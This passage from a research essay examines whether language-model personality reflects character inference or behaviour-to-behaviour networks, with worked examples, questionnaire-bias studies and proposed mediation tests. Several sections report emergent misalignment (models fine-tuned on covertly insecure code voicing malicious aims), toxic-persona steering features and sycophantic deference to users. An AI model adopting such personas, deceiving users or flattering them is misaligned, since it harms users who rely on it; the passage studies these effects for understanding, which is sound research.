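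| Round | Coupling 0.15 (*kJ* = 1.5) | Coupling 0.05 (*kJ* = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

With the stronger coupling, a small positive tendency reinforces itself until the average reaches 0.86, where each behavior is present 93% of the time. Starting from −0.10 leads to −0.86 by the same steps. Zero also satisfies the equation, but any disturbance moves the network away from it. With the weaker coupling, zero is the only solution, and the network returns to it after any disturbance. The change comes at *kJ* = 1 because, near zero, each round multiplies *m* by about *kJ*.

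The two networks respond differently to an outside push of 0.25 on every node. The weakly linked network rises to an average of 0.44 and returns to zero when the push stops. If the strongly linked network starts in its low state, at −0.86, the push eliminates that state and the network climbs to 0.93. When the push stops, it settles at 0.86 and stays there. This self-sustaining state is the mathematical form of Borsboom's idea that a depression can outlast the event that set it off. Epskamp and colleagues give the example of an annoying phone call from a mother-in-law, which could tip a person with a strongly connected network into depression, while a person with a weakly connected one might withstand anything short of a spouse's death.

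Mean-field results are approximate, and a small network will sometimes flip from one state to the other by chance, but the pattern still appears in simulation. The Santa Fe Institute chapter models a person's attitude toward something as a network of ten fully linked nodes and runs it a thousand times at each of two settings. The nodes vary almost independently at the low setting, equivalent to a coupling of 0.01, and nearly all line up for or against at the high setting, equivalent to 0.2.

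A single snapshot of many such networks would not prove that links produced the pattern, because a latent trait with two peaks in its distribution produces the same one. Watching one network over time is more informative. A basic latent-trait model has no tipping points, whereas Epskamp and colleagues expect a network near a tipping point to show early warnings, such as each day's state becoming more like the previous day's. But a hidden mood might also persist, so persistence alone would not rule out a common cause.

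### Questionnaires given to many models

Much of the evidence about personality in language models consists of snapshot correlations, with each model taking the place of a person. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reported early on that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much this kind of response bias matters. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, of which 46 had downloadable weights and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Existing answers from 20,993 people served as the comparison. Their model of an answer is

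answer = midpoint ± (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

with a plus sign for ordinary items and a minus sign for reverse-keyed ones. Imagine a respondent with an extraversion of 4 on a five-point scale and a bias of 0.5 toward agreeing. Noise aside, this respondent averages 4.5 on ordinary items and 2.5 on reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference between the two averages is 1, which puts the trait one point above the midpoint of 3. The mean of the two averages is 3.5, which is half a point too high and gives the bias.

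The same reasoning applies to a group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on ordinary items will score low on reverse-keyed items before reverse-scoring, so the two averages will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the averages will correlate positively.

| | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between the two averages, across the five traits | −0.82 to −0.69 | +0.61 to +0.81 |
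| Share of the differences between respondents due to bias | 9–16% | 81–90% |

Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Without them, the correlations are somewhat lower, ranging from 0.55 to 0.74 across the traits. Larger models were only slightly less biased than small ones. The proprietary models were less biased, matching the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but they had about twice as much bias as the typical person on openness and extraversion. Some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement, so the bias does not look like simple sycophancy.

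The 81–90% is a share of the differences between models, after setting noise aside, so it does not show that bias determines most of any given answer. The share would be high even with modest biases if models hardly differed in their traits, and Meyer and colleagues did find that models clustered near the midpoint of every trait. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) also found little variation between models. When 244 models from 49 families answered a Big Five questionnaire with items adapted for language models, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

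Bias also makes questionnaires seem more reliable than they are. Researchers usually take high correlations among an instrument's items as a sign that they measure the same thing. Meyer and colleagues extended the comparison to 29 instruments, including questionnaires about risk and choices between gambles. For the gambles, bias means preferring the option labeled B whether or not it is riskier. The average correlation between items across models was 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, which would normally count as very good, but about zero on balanced instruments.

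Counting the pairs of items explains the drop. Suppose a scale has ten items, five of them reverse-keyed, and the models differ only in bias. After the usual reverse-scoring, the 20 pairs of items with the same keying correlate positively and the 25 pairs with opposite keying correlate negatively, so the average correlation is slightly below zero. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the agreement among items at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

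In the main version of the study, the models answered each item in a fresh chat. With fixed weights and none of the earlier answers in the context, no answer could influence another, so the correlations between answers could not have come from links of the kind the network account proposes. Meyer and colleagues also ran versions in which earlier items stayed in the context, though not with the proprietary models. The relation to reverse-keying held in all ten versions they tried, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. Answers could have influenced each other in the shared-context versions, but the analysis did not test for this. Such a test would require changing an early answer and checking whether a later one changes.

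Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, also presented items one at a time, using 50 models and 45 questionnaires. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. The first component captured 47.1% of the variance, compared with 12.0% for the second. Questionnaires on topics as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for closure contributed to the first component.

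The items did not all correlate with this component in the same direction, as they would if it reflected only a general tendency to agree. Three raters judged what 289 of the items would imply about a person who agreed with them. Models at one end of the component tended to agree with items about feelings and bodily experience, while those at the other end tended to give socially desirable answers. Six such ratings together explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the component. Response bias could explain some of the rest.

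A common cause is plausible here. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that a possible source is developers training chatbots to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human, although models from the same company were often far apart. Zierahn and colleagues have more direct evidence. They compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants and found that it moved Big Five scores toward the socially desirable end. In their data, four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. If training pushes a model toward desirable answers in general, its agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability will rise together without affecting one another.

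### Response bias drawn as a network

To draw a network from answers like these, researchers usually link two items if they still correlate after controlling for all the others. Waldorp and Marsman (2020) prove in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* that when a single latent variable causes all the correlations, this method links every item to every other. Controlling for the latent variable itself would remove the links, but the method can control only for the other items, and a finite number of noisy items never fully reveals the latent variable.

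In one example, three items depend on a single latent variable with strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and do not influence one another. Each pair is still correlated after controlling for the remaining item, at 0.27 between the first item and each of the others and 0.11 between those two. A network drawn from these correlations would link all three items, with the strongest links going to the first. The first item would look central only because it depends most strongly on the latent variable.

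Response bias can serve as that latent variable. For example, four items about sociability might all be worded so that agreement means more of it, and a set of models might be equally sociable but differ in how readily they agree. If bias and noise have equal variance, each pair of items correlates at 0.5, and at 0.25 after controlling for the other two. The network then has six equal links, as the network account would predict for a tight cluster of sociable behaviors. If two of the items are replaced with reverse-keyed ones, and their scores are reversed as usual, the four links between the two kinds of item become −0.25. The network then seems to consist of two small clusters that suppress each other, although all four items are supposed to measure the same trait.

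A negative link between "I like parties" and the reversed score for staying home is an obvious sign that the model may be agreeing with statements regardless of their content. A questionnaire without reverse-keyed items gives no such sign. With data from that questionnaire, a network analyst would mistake this bias for links between the items, and a factor analyst would mistake it for a single strong factor called sociability. Balanced items and a separate estimate of the bias would protect both analysts from this mistake, but a network drawn from the corrected scores could still reflect another common cause, such as training toward desirable answers.

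Even when links are real, measuring each person once does not show their direction. The Santa Fe Institute chapter simulates twelve abilities, one of which strongly affects all the others while another is strongly affected by all the others. In a network drawn from one measurement per person, the ability that is affected by the others looks the most important. A long series of measurements from one simulated person correctly identifies the ability that affects the others.

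### Differences between models and influences within a conversation

The network account of a language model describes how one reply affects the next in the same conversation, whereas a correlation across models shows whether models that do more of one thing also do more of another. The effect and the correlation can have opposite signs, as with the fast and slow typists in the previous section. In the invented example below, an experimenter writes either a curt or a neutral first reply into many conversations and counts how often a dismissive reply follows.

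| | Usual rate of curt first replies | Dismissive later, after a curt first reply | Dismissive later, after a neutral first reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 80% |

Without intervention, model A is dismissive in 13% of conversations and model B in 64%, so curtness and dismissiveness are positively correlated across models. But within either model, a curt reply makes a dismissive one less likely, perhaps because the model compensates for it. Comparing models can also miss an effect that exists within each of them. If every model were curt half the time and dismissive half the time, there would be no differences between models to correlate, even if a curt reply raised the chance of a dismissive one from 30% to 70% in all of them.

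Questioning the same model repeatedly may not solve this. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) collected 401 sets of answers from each of three older GPT models. They treated each model as a population to sample from, but acknowledged that it might be more like an individual. The factors they found did not match those in people, and one model's answers to some items varied so little that they could not analyze any of its answers.

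In such a design, correlations between items depend on what the answers in one set have in common. If a researcher asks each item in a fresh chat with the same settings, pairing answer 17 to one item with answer 17 to another is arbitrary, and any correlation is due to chance. If the items share a context, earlier answers can affect later ones. Peereboom and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, from one set to the next. A high temperature makes unusual answers more likely on every item in the set, so temperature is a common cause that the experimenters introduced.

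Assigning a persona to a model adds another source of correlation between its answers. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) assigned personas to its models before giving them a Big Five questionnaire. Their answers to different items then agreed with one another as well as human respondents' answers do, but the scores hardly predicted behavior (correlation about 0.06). A persona can make a model's answers about sociability consistent without making it act more sociably in a task.

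The same study also gave models a questionnaire and a behavioral test, either in one session or in separate ones. In the test of sycophancy, the tendency to defer to users and tell them what they want to hear, several models rarely deferred when their questionnaire answers were still in the context, but often did when the answers were not. A study that only correlated questionnaire scores with behavior across models, with the two measured in separate chats, would have missed this effect of earlier answers.

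## Inferring a character from earlier behavior

Some models defer to users less often when their own questionnaire answers are still in the context. Character inference could explain effects like this. It is the strongest form of the latent-trait account for conversations, because the model's estimate of who is speaking can change with every reply.

### Averaging over possible characters

The idea has an exact form:

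P(next behavior | context) = Σ P(next behavior | character, context) × P(character | context)

P(character | context) is how likely a given character is, given the context, and P(next behavior | character, context) is how likely that character is to produce the next behavior in that context. The sum is over all the characters the model can represent.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same averaging to explain how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. After reading "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it on that exercise. Xie and colleagues suggest that documents have a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a short biography, and that a model has to infer the concept to predict the rest of the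 document. They proved that the model's best guess approaches the right answer as examples accumulate, provided that each document is generated from one concept and the examples distinguish that concept clearly enough from the others. They also trained small networks on artificial documents. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and this depended on the training documents having hidden concepts.

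*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. However, the concepts in their proof are properties of documents, and the proof does not involve speakers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply similar reasoning to characters, an idea they attribute to several earlier writers. On their account, a language model learns from novels, forums and interviews to simulate many characters. Training it as an assistant then raises the probability of characters who would give the replies in the training data. This still leaves a range of possible assistants, which the conversation narrows further.

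Suppose there are only two possible characters. The warm one acts warmly with probability 0.8 and the cold one with probability 0.2. If both are equally likely at the start, the chance that the first act is warm is 0.50. The warm character is four times as likely as the cold one to act warmly, so observing one warm act raises the warm character's probability to 0.80. The chance that the next act is warm is then 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.68.

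| Warm acts so far | Probability of the warm character | Chance that the next act is warm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The last column never passes 0.80, because even the warm character is cold a fifth of the time. The acts can be of different kinds, such as asking how the user is feeling and then encouraging the user, so the formula predicts spillover as well as carryover.

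Within each character, acts don't influence each other, so local independence holds. The table of extraverts and introverts used the same probabilities, so 0.68 was also the share of party-lovers who liked people. There it described a population in which liking parties had no effect on anything, whereas here it describes what the model does after a warm act appears in its context.

### How a strong starting estimate resists and gives way

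Developers train assistants to be warm, so equal starting probabilities are unrealistic. If the warm character starts with a probability of 0.99, a single cold act hardly changes it.

| Cold acts so far | Probability of the warm character | Chance that the next act is warm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.777 |
| 2 | 0.861 | 0.717 |
| 3 | 0.607 | 0.564 |
| 4 | 0.279 | 0.367 |
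| 5 | 0.088 | 0.253 |

This may explain why trained assistants stay in character after an occasional lapse in tone, and it suggests that this stability can end quickly. Each cold act divides the odds of the warm character by four, from 99 to about 25, then 6, then 1.5, and most of the change in behavior comes between the second act and the fourth.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a curve of this shape in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They asked it whether various statements were something it would say. Before each question they placed up to 128 earlier exchanges, in which the assistant's yes-or-no answers fitted a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also steered the model toward or away from the persona. Their equation for the logarithm of the odds that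 the next answer fits the persona is

log-odds = *b* + *am* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

where *b* reflects the starting estimate, *m* is the strength of steering, *N* is the number of earlier answers, and *a*, *γ* and *α* are constants fitted to the data. Steering thus acts like a change in the starting estimate, while earlier answers act as evidence. The equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's average behavior at 0.98.

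In the warm-and-cold example, every act shifts the log-odds on the warm character by the same amount. Llama's log-odds rose more slowly than that as answers accumulated, which the exponent 1 − *α* allows for. A more serious problem is that a network model predicts nearly the same equation. In an Ising model, if *N* linked nodes are all present, the log-odds that the next node is present are 2*τ* + 2*JN*. If 2*τ* is written as *b* and 2*J* as *γ*, this is Bigelow and colleagues' equation without the steering term and the exponent. The equation's good fit therefore doesn't favor character inference over a direct effect of each earlier answer on the next answer.

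### Why forcing a behavior works like observing it

For people, forcing a behavior tells a common cause from a network. The argument that this test fails for language models has three premises:

1. A model trained to predict text uses a speaker's words as evidence about the speaker.
2. It does this whether the model produced those words or someone inserted them, so forcing a behavior works like observing it.
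3. In the human writing it learned from, related behaviors go together, possibly because of a common cause.

If all three conditions hold and two behaviors are correlated in people, then a model's showing one of them in a reply affects how likely it is to show the other in later replies. This can happen even if the model lacks the common cause that produced the correlation in people.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this kind of inference with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, which do not include what the expert knew. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice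 as it would the expert's and predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. To avoid it, the model would have to treat its choice as an intervention, which provides no evidence about anything before it. They simulated choices among five slot machines over twenty rounds. When the program took its own past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them and often settled on the wrong machine. They extend the argument to language models, where the hidden variable could be a writer's intention or emotional state.

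Applied to the warm and cold characters with equal starting odds, the argument gives these predictions:

| | Chance that the next act is warm |
| --- | --- |
| A person of unknown character, after a spontaneous warm act | 0.68 |
| A person of unknown character, after a forced warm act | 0.50 |
| A text predictor, after either kind of warm act | 0.68 |

No fact outside the text makes the speaker warm or cold, whereas the prize's location is fixed regardless of what the model chooses. Choosing a character at random at the start of each conversation and acting as that character throughout would produce exactly the same distribution of conversations as choosing each act with the formula. A model that infers its character from its own acts may therefore not be making an error, in which case training would be less likely to remove this habit than to remove false beliefs about boxes.

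The forcing test therefore does not distinguish between the two accounts here. If inserting a curt reply makes dismissive replies more common, the curt reply may have directly raised their probability, or it may have changed the model's estimate of who is speaking.

### Do models use earlier words as evidence about a speaker?

Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from training rather than from conversation. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, makes it express malicious aims on unrelated subjects. Marks and colleagues explain that this training makes the model more likely to portray characters who would write such code, including malicious ones. They point out that the effect disappears if the user in the training data asks for insecure code, since writing the same code on request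 reveals nothing bad about the writer.

The pattern is less clear in smaller models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on two versions of insecure code, one presented as teaching material. The first training step pushed the model slightly more toward misaligned answers when the code lacked this innocent explanation. But after training, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time if trained on the ordinary version and 4.5–8.0% if trained on the teaching version, the reverse of what character inference predicts.

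The formula also implies that the next act will, on average, leave the forecast unchanged. After one warm act, the chance of another is 0.68. If the next act is warm, the forecast rises to 0.76, and if it is cold, the forecast returns to 0.50. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.68 again. This is called the martingale property, and a strict Bayesian learner must have it when the order of the evidence does not matter. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites research showing that language models violate it, so the formula is at best an approximation. The argument about forcing, however, requires only that earlier behavior shift the model toward characters who fit it.

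### Do inserted words count as the model's own?

The second premise is true by construction when the text is identical. The weights and the context determine the probability of every next word, so a curt reply typed by an experimenter has the same effect as the same reply written by the model, provided that neither comes with hidden reasoning. In practice, experimenters often insert replies that the model would have been unlikely to write, and the model may respond to those differently.

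*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) shows that trained assistants are sensitive to whether they are reading their own answers or another model's. The study measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token, while five models read answers to the same twenty prompts. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The gap was close to zero in the smallest assistants, with about two billion parameters, and reached 0.1–0.4 nats (units of entropy) in those with about seventy billion. The study also tested versions of two models from before assistant training, and these showed essentially no gap.

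Assistants can also report that someone else started their reply. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food, but started its answer for it with "Haggis is". They then had it judge whether someone else had written that opening. Across five topics, the model assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment with Claude models. The experimenters forced a model's one-word answer to be a random word, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if the experimenters had added activations representing the word while the model was processing the earlier text. Adding them after the forced word had no such effect, so the model's judgment depended partly on whether the word matched its earlier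 activations.

Trained assistants therefore have some of the information they would need to discount a forced behavior, but these experiments did not test whether they do so when estimating a character. Bigelow and colleagues' results suggest that they do not discount it completely, since all the persona answers in that study were inserted and still changed what the model said next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* provides weaker evidence of the same kind. In this 2026 study, inserting a sentence that endorsed a model's second-choice action into its reasoning made the model more likely to take that action. Comparisons with neutral sentences indicated that the sentence's content caused most of the shift. However, a sentence that recommends an action can have this effect without changing the model's estimate of a character.

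An experimenter can avoid most of the problem by sampling many first replies from the model and keeping one that happens to be curt. Because the model wrote the reply itself, the text contains nothing foreign to it, and forcing the reply is the same as observing it.

### Activation directions that represent character

If an estimate of character links different behaviors, it should appear somewhere in the activations. A common way to look for it is to subtract average activations, as in the earlier curtness example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the result a persona vector. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found such vectors for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Steering with a vector produced the corresponding behavior, and system prompts, training data and examples in the context all shifted the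 model along it. The examples are the most relevant here because they show that behavior in the context can shift the model along the same vector that produces more of that behavior.

Research on emergent misalignment found directions with broader effects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, separated GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 that increased most after training on bad advice. When they steered the model with each of these, ten strongly affected misalignment. The most effective, called the "toxic persona", was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with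 Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and the web texts most closely associated with the effective features included recurring stories about villains.

Nadaf searched for the directions before any harmful training. He ran identical replies through the same model twice, after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Because the replies were the same, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. The directions found this way in four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Blocking them throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the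 time.

This is strong evidence that one small set of directions can affect many behaviors. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have had no bad behavior to generalize. Nadaf's results also all come from one model.

Wang and colleagues' ten features also fit poorly with the idea that a single trait causes all the misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct rather than moving the model toward a harmful character. It proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while preserving the questionnaire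 answers the model gives under each persona.

Directions in a model's activations are better for detecting ordinary personality traits than for changing them. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then found directions that predicted the scores. These directions correctly separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait. Steering the model along the extraversion direction reliably changed which statements it chose as describing itself. However, steering had little effect when the model wrote open-ended text or when the prompt contained other information about the character.

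Most of these studies change a model's weights or activations, so they don't show whether the model's own replies move it along the same directions during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this question. Three models played 275 roles, and between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70% of the differences between the roles' activations. The main dimension runs from roles such as consultant and reviewer to fantastical ones such as ghost and bard, with the default assistant near the consultant's end. The models drifted away from that end during conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, but hardly at all during coding.

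The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on this dimension, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said and less on where the model was before. But their analysis did not include the earlier position as a predictor, and users write their messages partly in response to the model's replies. A curt reply that annoys the user, for example, could still influence the next reply through the user's answer.

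### What if human personality is itself a network?

A network theorist can accept everything so far and still dispute where the correlations came from. Perhaps curtness promotes dismissiveness in people, and the model has learned how often one follows the other. Marks and colleagues' explanation is consistent with this. They connect insecure code with harmful intentions by observing that "a person who does one is more likely to do the other", which is true whether the two have a common cause or one leads to the other.

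In the three-behavior example, the network and the hidden trait both give a probability of 0.81 for dismissiveness given curtness, so training text may not determine which of the two a model learns. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would follow a curt reply with a dismissive one 81% of the time, whether the writers' behaviors influenced one another or came from a common trait. In either case, the model might summarize the writers as characters, or it might learn only which behaviors tend to follow which.

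Finding an activation direction that tracks character may not show whether the model infers a character or earlier behaviors directly influence later ones. In a network with equal links, the forecast for the next behavior depends only on how many earlier behaviors were present and how many were absent. The same is true of a forecast based on the warm and cold characters. A direction that encoded this count would look like an estimate of warmth, and steering along it would affect many behaviors, but it could equally be the sum of the earlier behaviors' direct effects.

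The order of a person's acts can also be informative. People sometimes snap and then apologize, and a model can learn that pattern from their writing. Order makes no difference if there are two fixed characters whose acts are independent, so one warm act and one cold act bring the forecast back to 0.50 whichever came first. Order does matter if recent replies affect the forecast more than older ones. But Xie and colleagues found that the order of examples mattered even in their artificial data, where a hidden concept governed every document, so an order effect would rule out only the simplest kind of character inference.

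## What a network account claims about a language model, and how to test it

If inserting a curt reply makes later replies more dismissive, both a network account and character inference can explain it. They differ in their more detailed predictions, such as whether the effect depends on an intermediate behavior and how it varies across pairs of behaviors. To derive these predictions, a researcher must decide what the nodes and links would be.

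### Candidate nodes and links

An answer to a questionnaire item is the simplest node. Answers are easy to record and rewrite, and a link is the change in one answer when an earlier answer in the same context changes. However, such a link may only reflect the model staying consistent with what it has already said, as when a model that has claimed to like parties then claims to like crowds. Much of the agreement between answers also arises without links. *When AI Takes the Couch (2025)* compared chatbots' answers to questions about themselves when all the questions were in one conversation and when each was in a fresh chat. The fresh chats kept 75.2% of the recurring themes that coders counted in the full conversations, so influence between answers could account for only about a quarter of them.

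A behavior in one reply, such as curtness, is closer to what Cramer and colleagues meant by a component, and it is what users notice. But someone has to judge whether each reply shows the behavior, and a judge who tends to call short replies dismissive will create a correlation between curtness and dismissiveness. When both occur in the same reply, it is also hard to tell which came first.

The nodes could also be internal features, meaning directions in a model's activations, as in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models (2025)*. Experimenters can set a feature by steering, without inserting any text. But features overlap. In *Stories in Space (2026)*, steering a model's representation of sadness also changed its representation of anger. The two may be linked, or the direction used for sadness may contain some anger. Broad features are a worse problem, because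 if one node is a direction for "rude character" that drives all the others, the network account becomes the latent-trait account, as it did when a need for company drove every sociable behavior.

The tests below mostly use nodes that are behaviors in separate replies. Between such nodes, a link from curtness to dismissiveness means that a curt reply directly changes the probability of a later dismissive one, rather than through a changed estimate of who is speaking or through a third behavior.

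### Differences from a human network

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how earlier text influences later text inside a model. For each token, the model stores keys, which work like an index, and values, which hold content. It compares each later token with the stored keys and mixes in the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token draws on 64,000 such connections to earlier tokens. Information flows only forward through them, so a later reply cannot change what the model stored for an earlier one.

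Two behaviors can still reinforce each other, but only from one reply to the next. For example, a curt reply makes the next one more dismissive, which makes the one after that more curt. The earlier example of parties and people has this form, because each week's levels depended on the week before. It becomes a model of a conversation if we replace weeks with turns.

The example assumed that enthusiasm fades by itself, but a curt reply doesn't fade, because it stays in the context word for word. If its influence declines, either the model is giving older text less weight or newer replies are outweighing it.

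All activation in a model's network ends with the conversation, so the network would have to settle again in every new chat, whereas a person's equilibrium can last for years. Lasting differences between models would have to come from their weights, which determine both the links and the resting levels.

Link strengths also cannot change during a conversation, although the context may alter their effect. A person can learn that one sharp remark need not lead to a quarrel, but a model with fixed weights cannot learn this permanently. A system prompt that demands courtesy might still make a curt reply have less effect. The strength of the link between curtness and dismissiveness is a summary of how the model responds, not a single number in its weights. It may differ between a coding session and a conversation about a divorce, so an experimenter has to estimate it for a particular set of user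 messages. However, the experimenter can run the same network thousands of times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person.

### Acting out a network

A model can also follow a network it has been given, which is different from having one of its own. Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) created simulated therapy patients this way in *SimAI*, using material from 516 published psychotherapy cases. A model called the Observer reads a patient's profile and draws a network of behaviors, emotions, thoughts, bodily sensations and outside events. In one example, anxiety leads to difficulty concentrating, while missing work and hearing voices reinforce each other. A second model, the Actor, receives the network and plays the patient.

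Clinicians defined the five types of node and decided which relationships patients with a given disorder might not recognize at first. The Actor keeps some of these relationships hidden until the conversation brings them out. During training, the Observer reconstructed a network from each simulated conversation, and the Actor learned to produce conversations whose reconstructed network resembled the original. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees gave the simulated patients an average authenticity rating of 4.6 out of 5.

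The Actor's context includes the network description at every turn. As a common cause, the description can make one reply anxious and a later one evasive even if the first has no effect on the second. To test whether the anxious reply affects the later one, an experimenter would have to replace the anxious reply while keeping the description. Li, Narang and colleagues also caution that a match between the conversation and the network does not show that the network captures the mechanisms behind real patients' behavior.

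### Blocking the middle of a chain

Suppose curtness (A) is linked to dismissiveness (B), and dismissiveness is linked to refusing further help (C), but A and C have no link of their own. Both links have a strength of 0.5 and work in both directions. If we measure each behavior from its resting level, the rules are

B = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × C

C = 0.5 × B

where the values on the right come from the previous turn. Now an experimenter keeps A at 1 in every reply.

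| Turns after A is set to 1 | B | C | C if B is held at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Eventually | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

All of A's influence on C passes through B, so blocking B removes it. Character inference predicts instead that the influence of an earlier reply can last through a neutral one, meaning a reply that both characters are equally likely to write. With the warm and cold characters from the previous section, one warm act raises the chance of another from 0.50 to 0.68. If the next reply is neutral, it doesn't change the estimate of which character is writing, so the chance of a warm act in the third reply is still 0.68.

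The matching experiment uses four versions of one conversation. The first reply is either curt or neutral. The second is either whatever the model writes or a fixed, ordinary reply that is not dismissive. The user's messages are the same in all four versions, and the outcome is how often the model refuses further help in the third reply. Comparing curt with neutral first replies measures the effect of curtness twice, once when it can change how dismissive the second reply is and once when it can't.

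*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* applies most of the procedure to task performance. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and had the model rewrite every later reply, while the user's messages stayed the same. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations, although on average 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation changed nothing. Since these conversations had all gone badly, there was more room for improvement than for decline. Rewriting all the later replies captures the whole effect of the edited reply, including any effect that passes through the replies in between. A mediation test must also hold one of those replies fixed. It also needs a different filler, because "Acknowledged" is itself curt.

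Replaying the user's messages deliberately prevents the model from influencing its own later behavior by annoying the user and changing their reply. That influence would be a real feedback loop, but one of its steps would be a person's reaction.

If curtness still affects refusals when dismissiveness is blocked, the chain is wrong, but a network theorist can add a direct link from curtness to refusal. Researchers therefore have to estimate the links from one set of conversations and test them on another. If the effect disappears, character inference could also explain this. A model that gives older text less weight may have partly discounted the curt reply by the third turn, whereas a dismissive second reply would have supplied fresh evidence of a rude character. Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking a yes-or-no question about further help immediately after the curt reply,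 which leaves no room for a dismissive remark first. The chain predicts no effect on that question, while character inference predicts its largest effect.

Character inference could explain even that result if it used two traits. Suppose characters differ separately in brusqueness and in unwillingness to help. Curtness is evidence only of brusqueness, refusal only of unwillingness, and dismissiveness of both. A curt reply is then no evidence of unwillingness until a dismissive one follows it. The mediation test can therefore refute the inference of a single trait, but not of several.

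### Spillover as a product

Another test compares how strongly different behaviors affect one another. Let S(A, C) be the change in the probability of C when an earlier reply shows A instead of being neutral. Suppose the model considers only two characters, one polite and one rude, and that earlier behavior matters only as evidence about which of them is speaking. Then

S(A, C) = (rise in the probability of the rude character after A) × (how much likelier C is from the rude character than from the polite one)

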